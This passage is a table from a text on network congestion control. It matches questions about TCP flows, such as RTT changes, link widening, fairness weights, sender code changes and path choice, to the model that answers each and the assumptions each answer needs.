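| What does a flow lose when its RTT doubles? | Formula | The flow is long, timeouts are rare and the loss rate stays the same |
| How do all the rates change when a link is widened? | Purpose | Routes are fixed, flows are long and respond to the same signal, each link drops the same fraction of every flow's packets, and the rates settle |
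| Should distant flows get less? | Purpose, to state the choice | People still have to choose the weights |
| What happens if someone changes a sender's code? | The new code, then the formula and purpose that follow from it | The new sender still has a steady relation between loss and rate |
| Will traffic move to a less congested path? | None of the three; the routers' rules decide | Each flow has a single path that its sender cannot choose |
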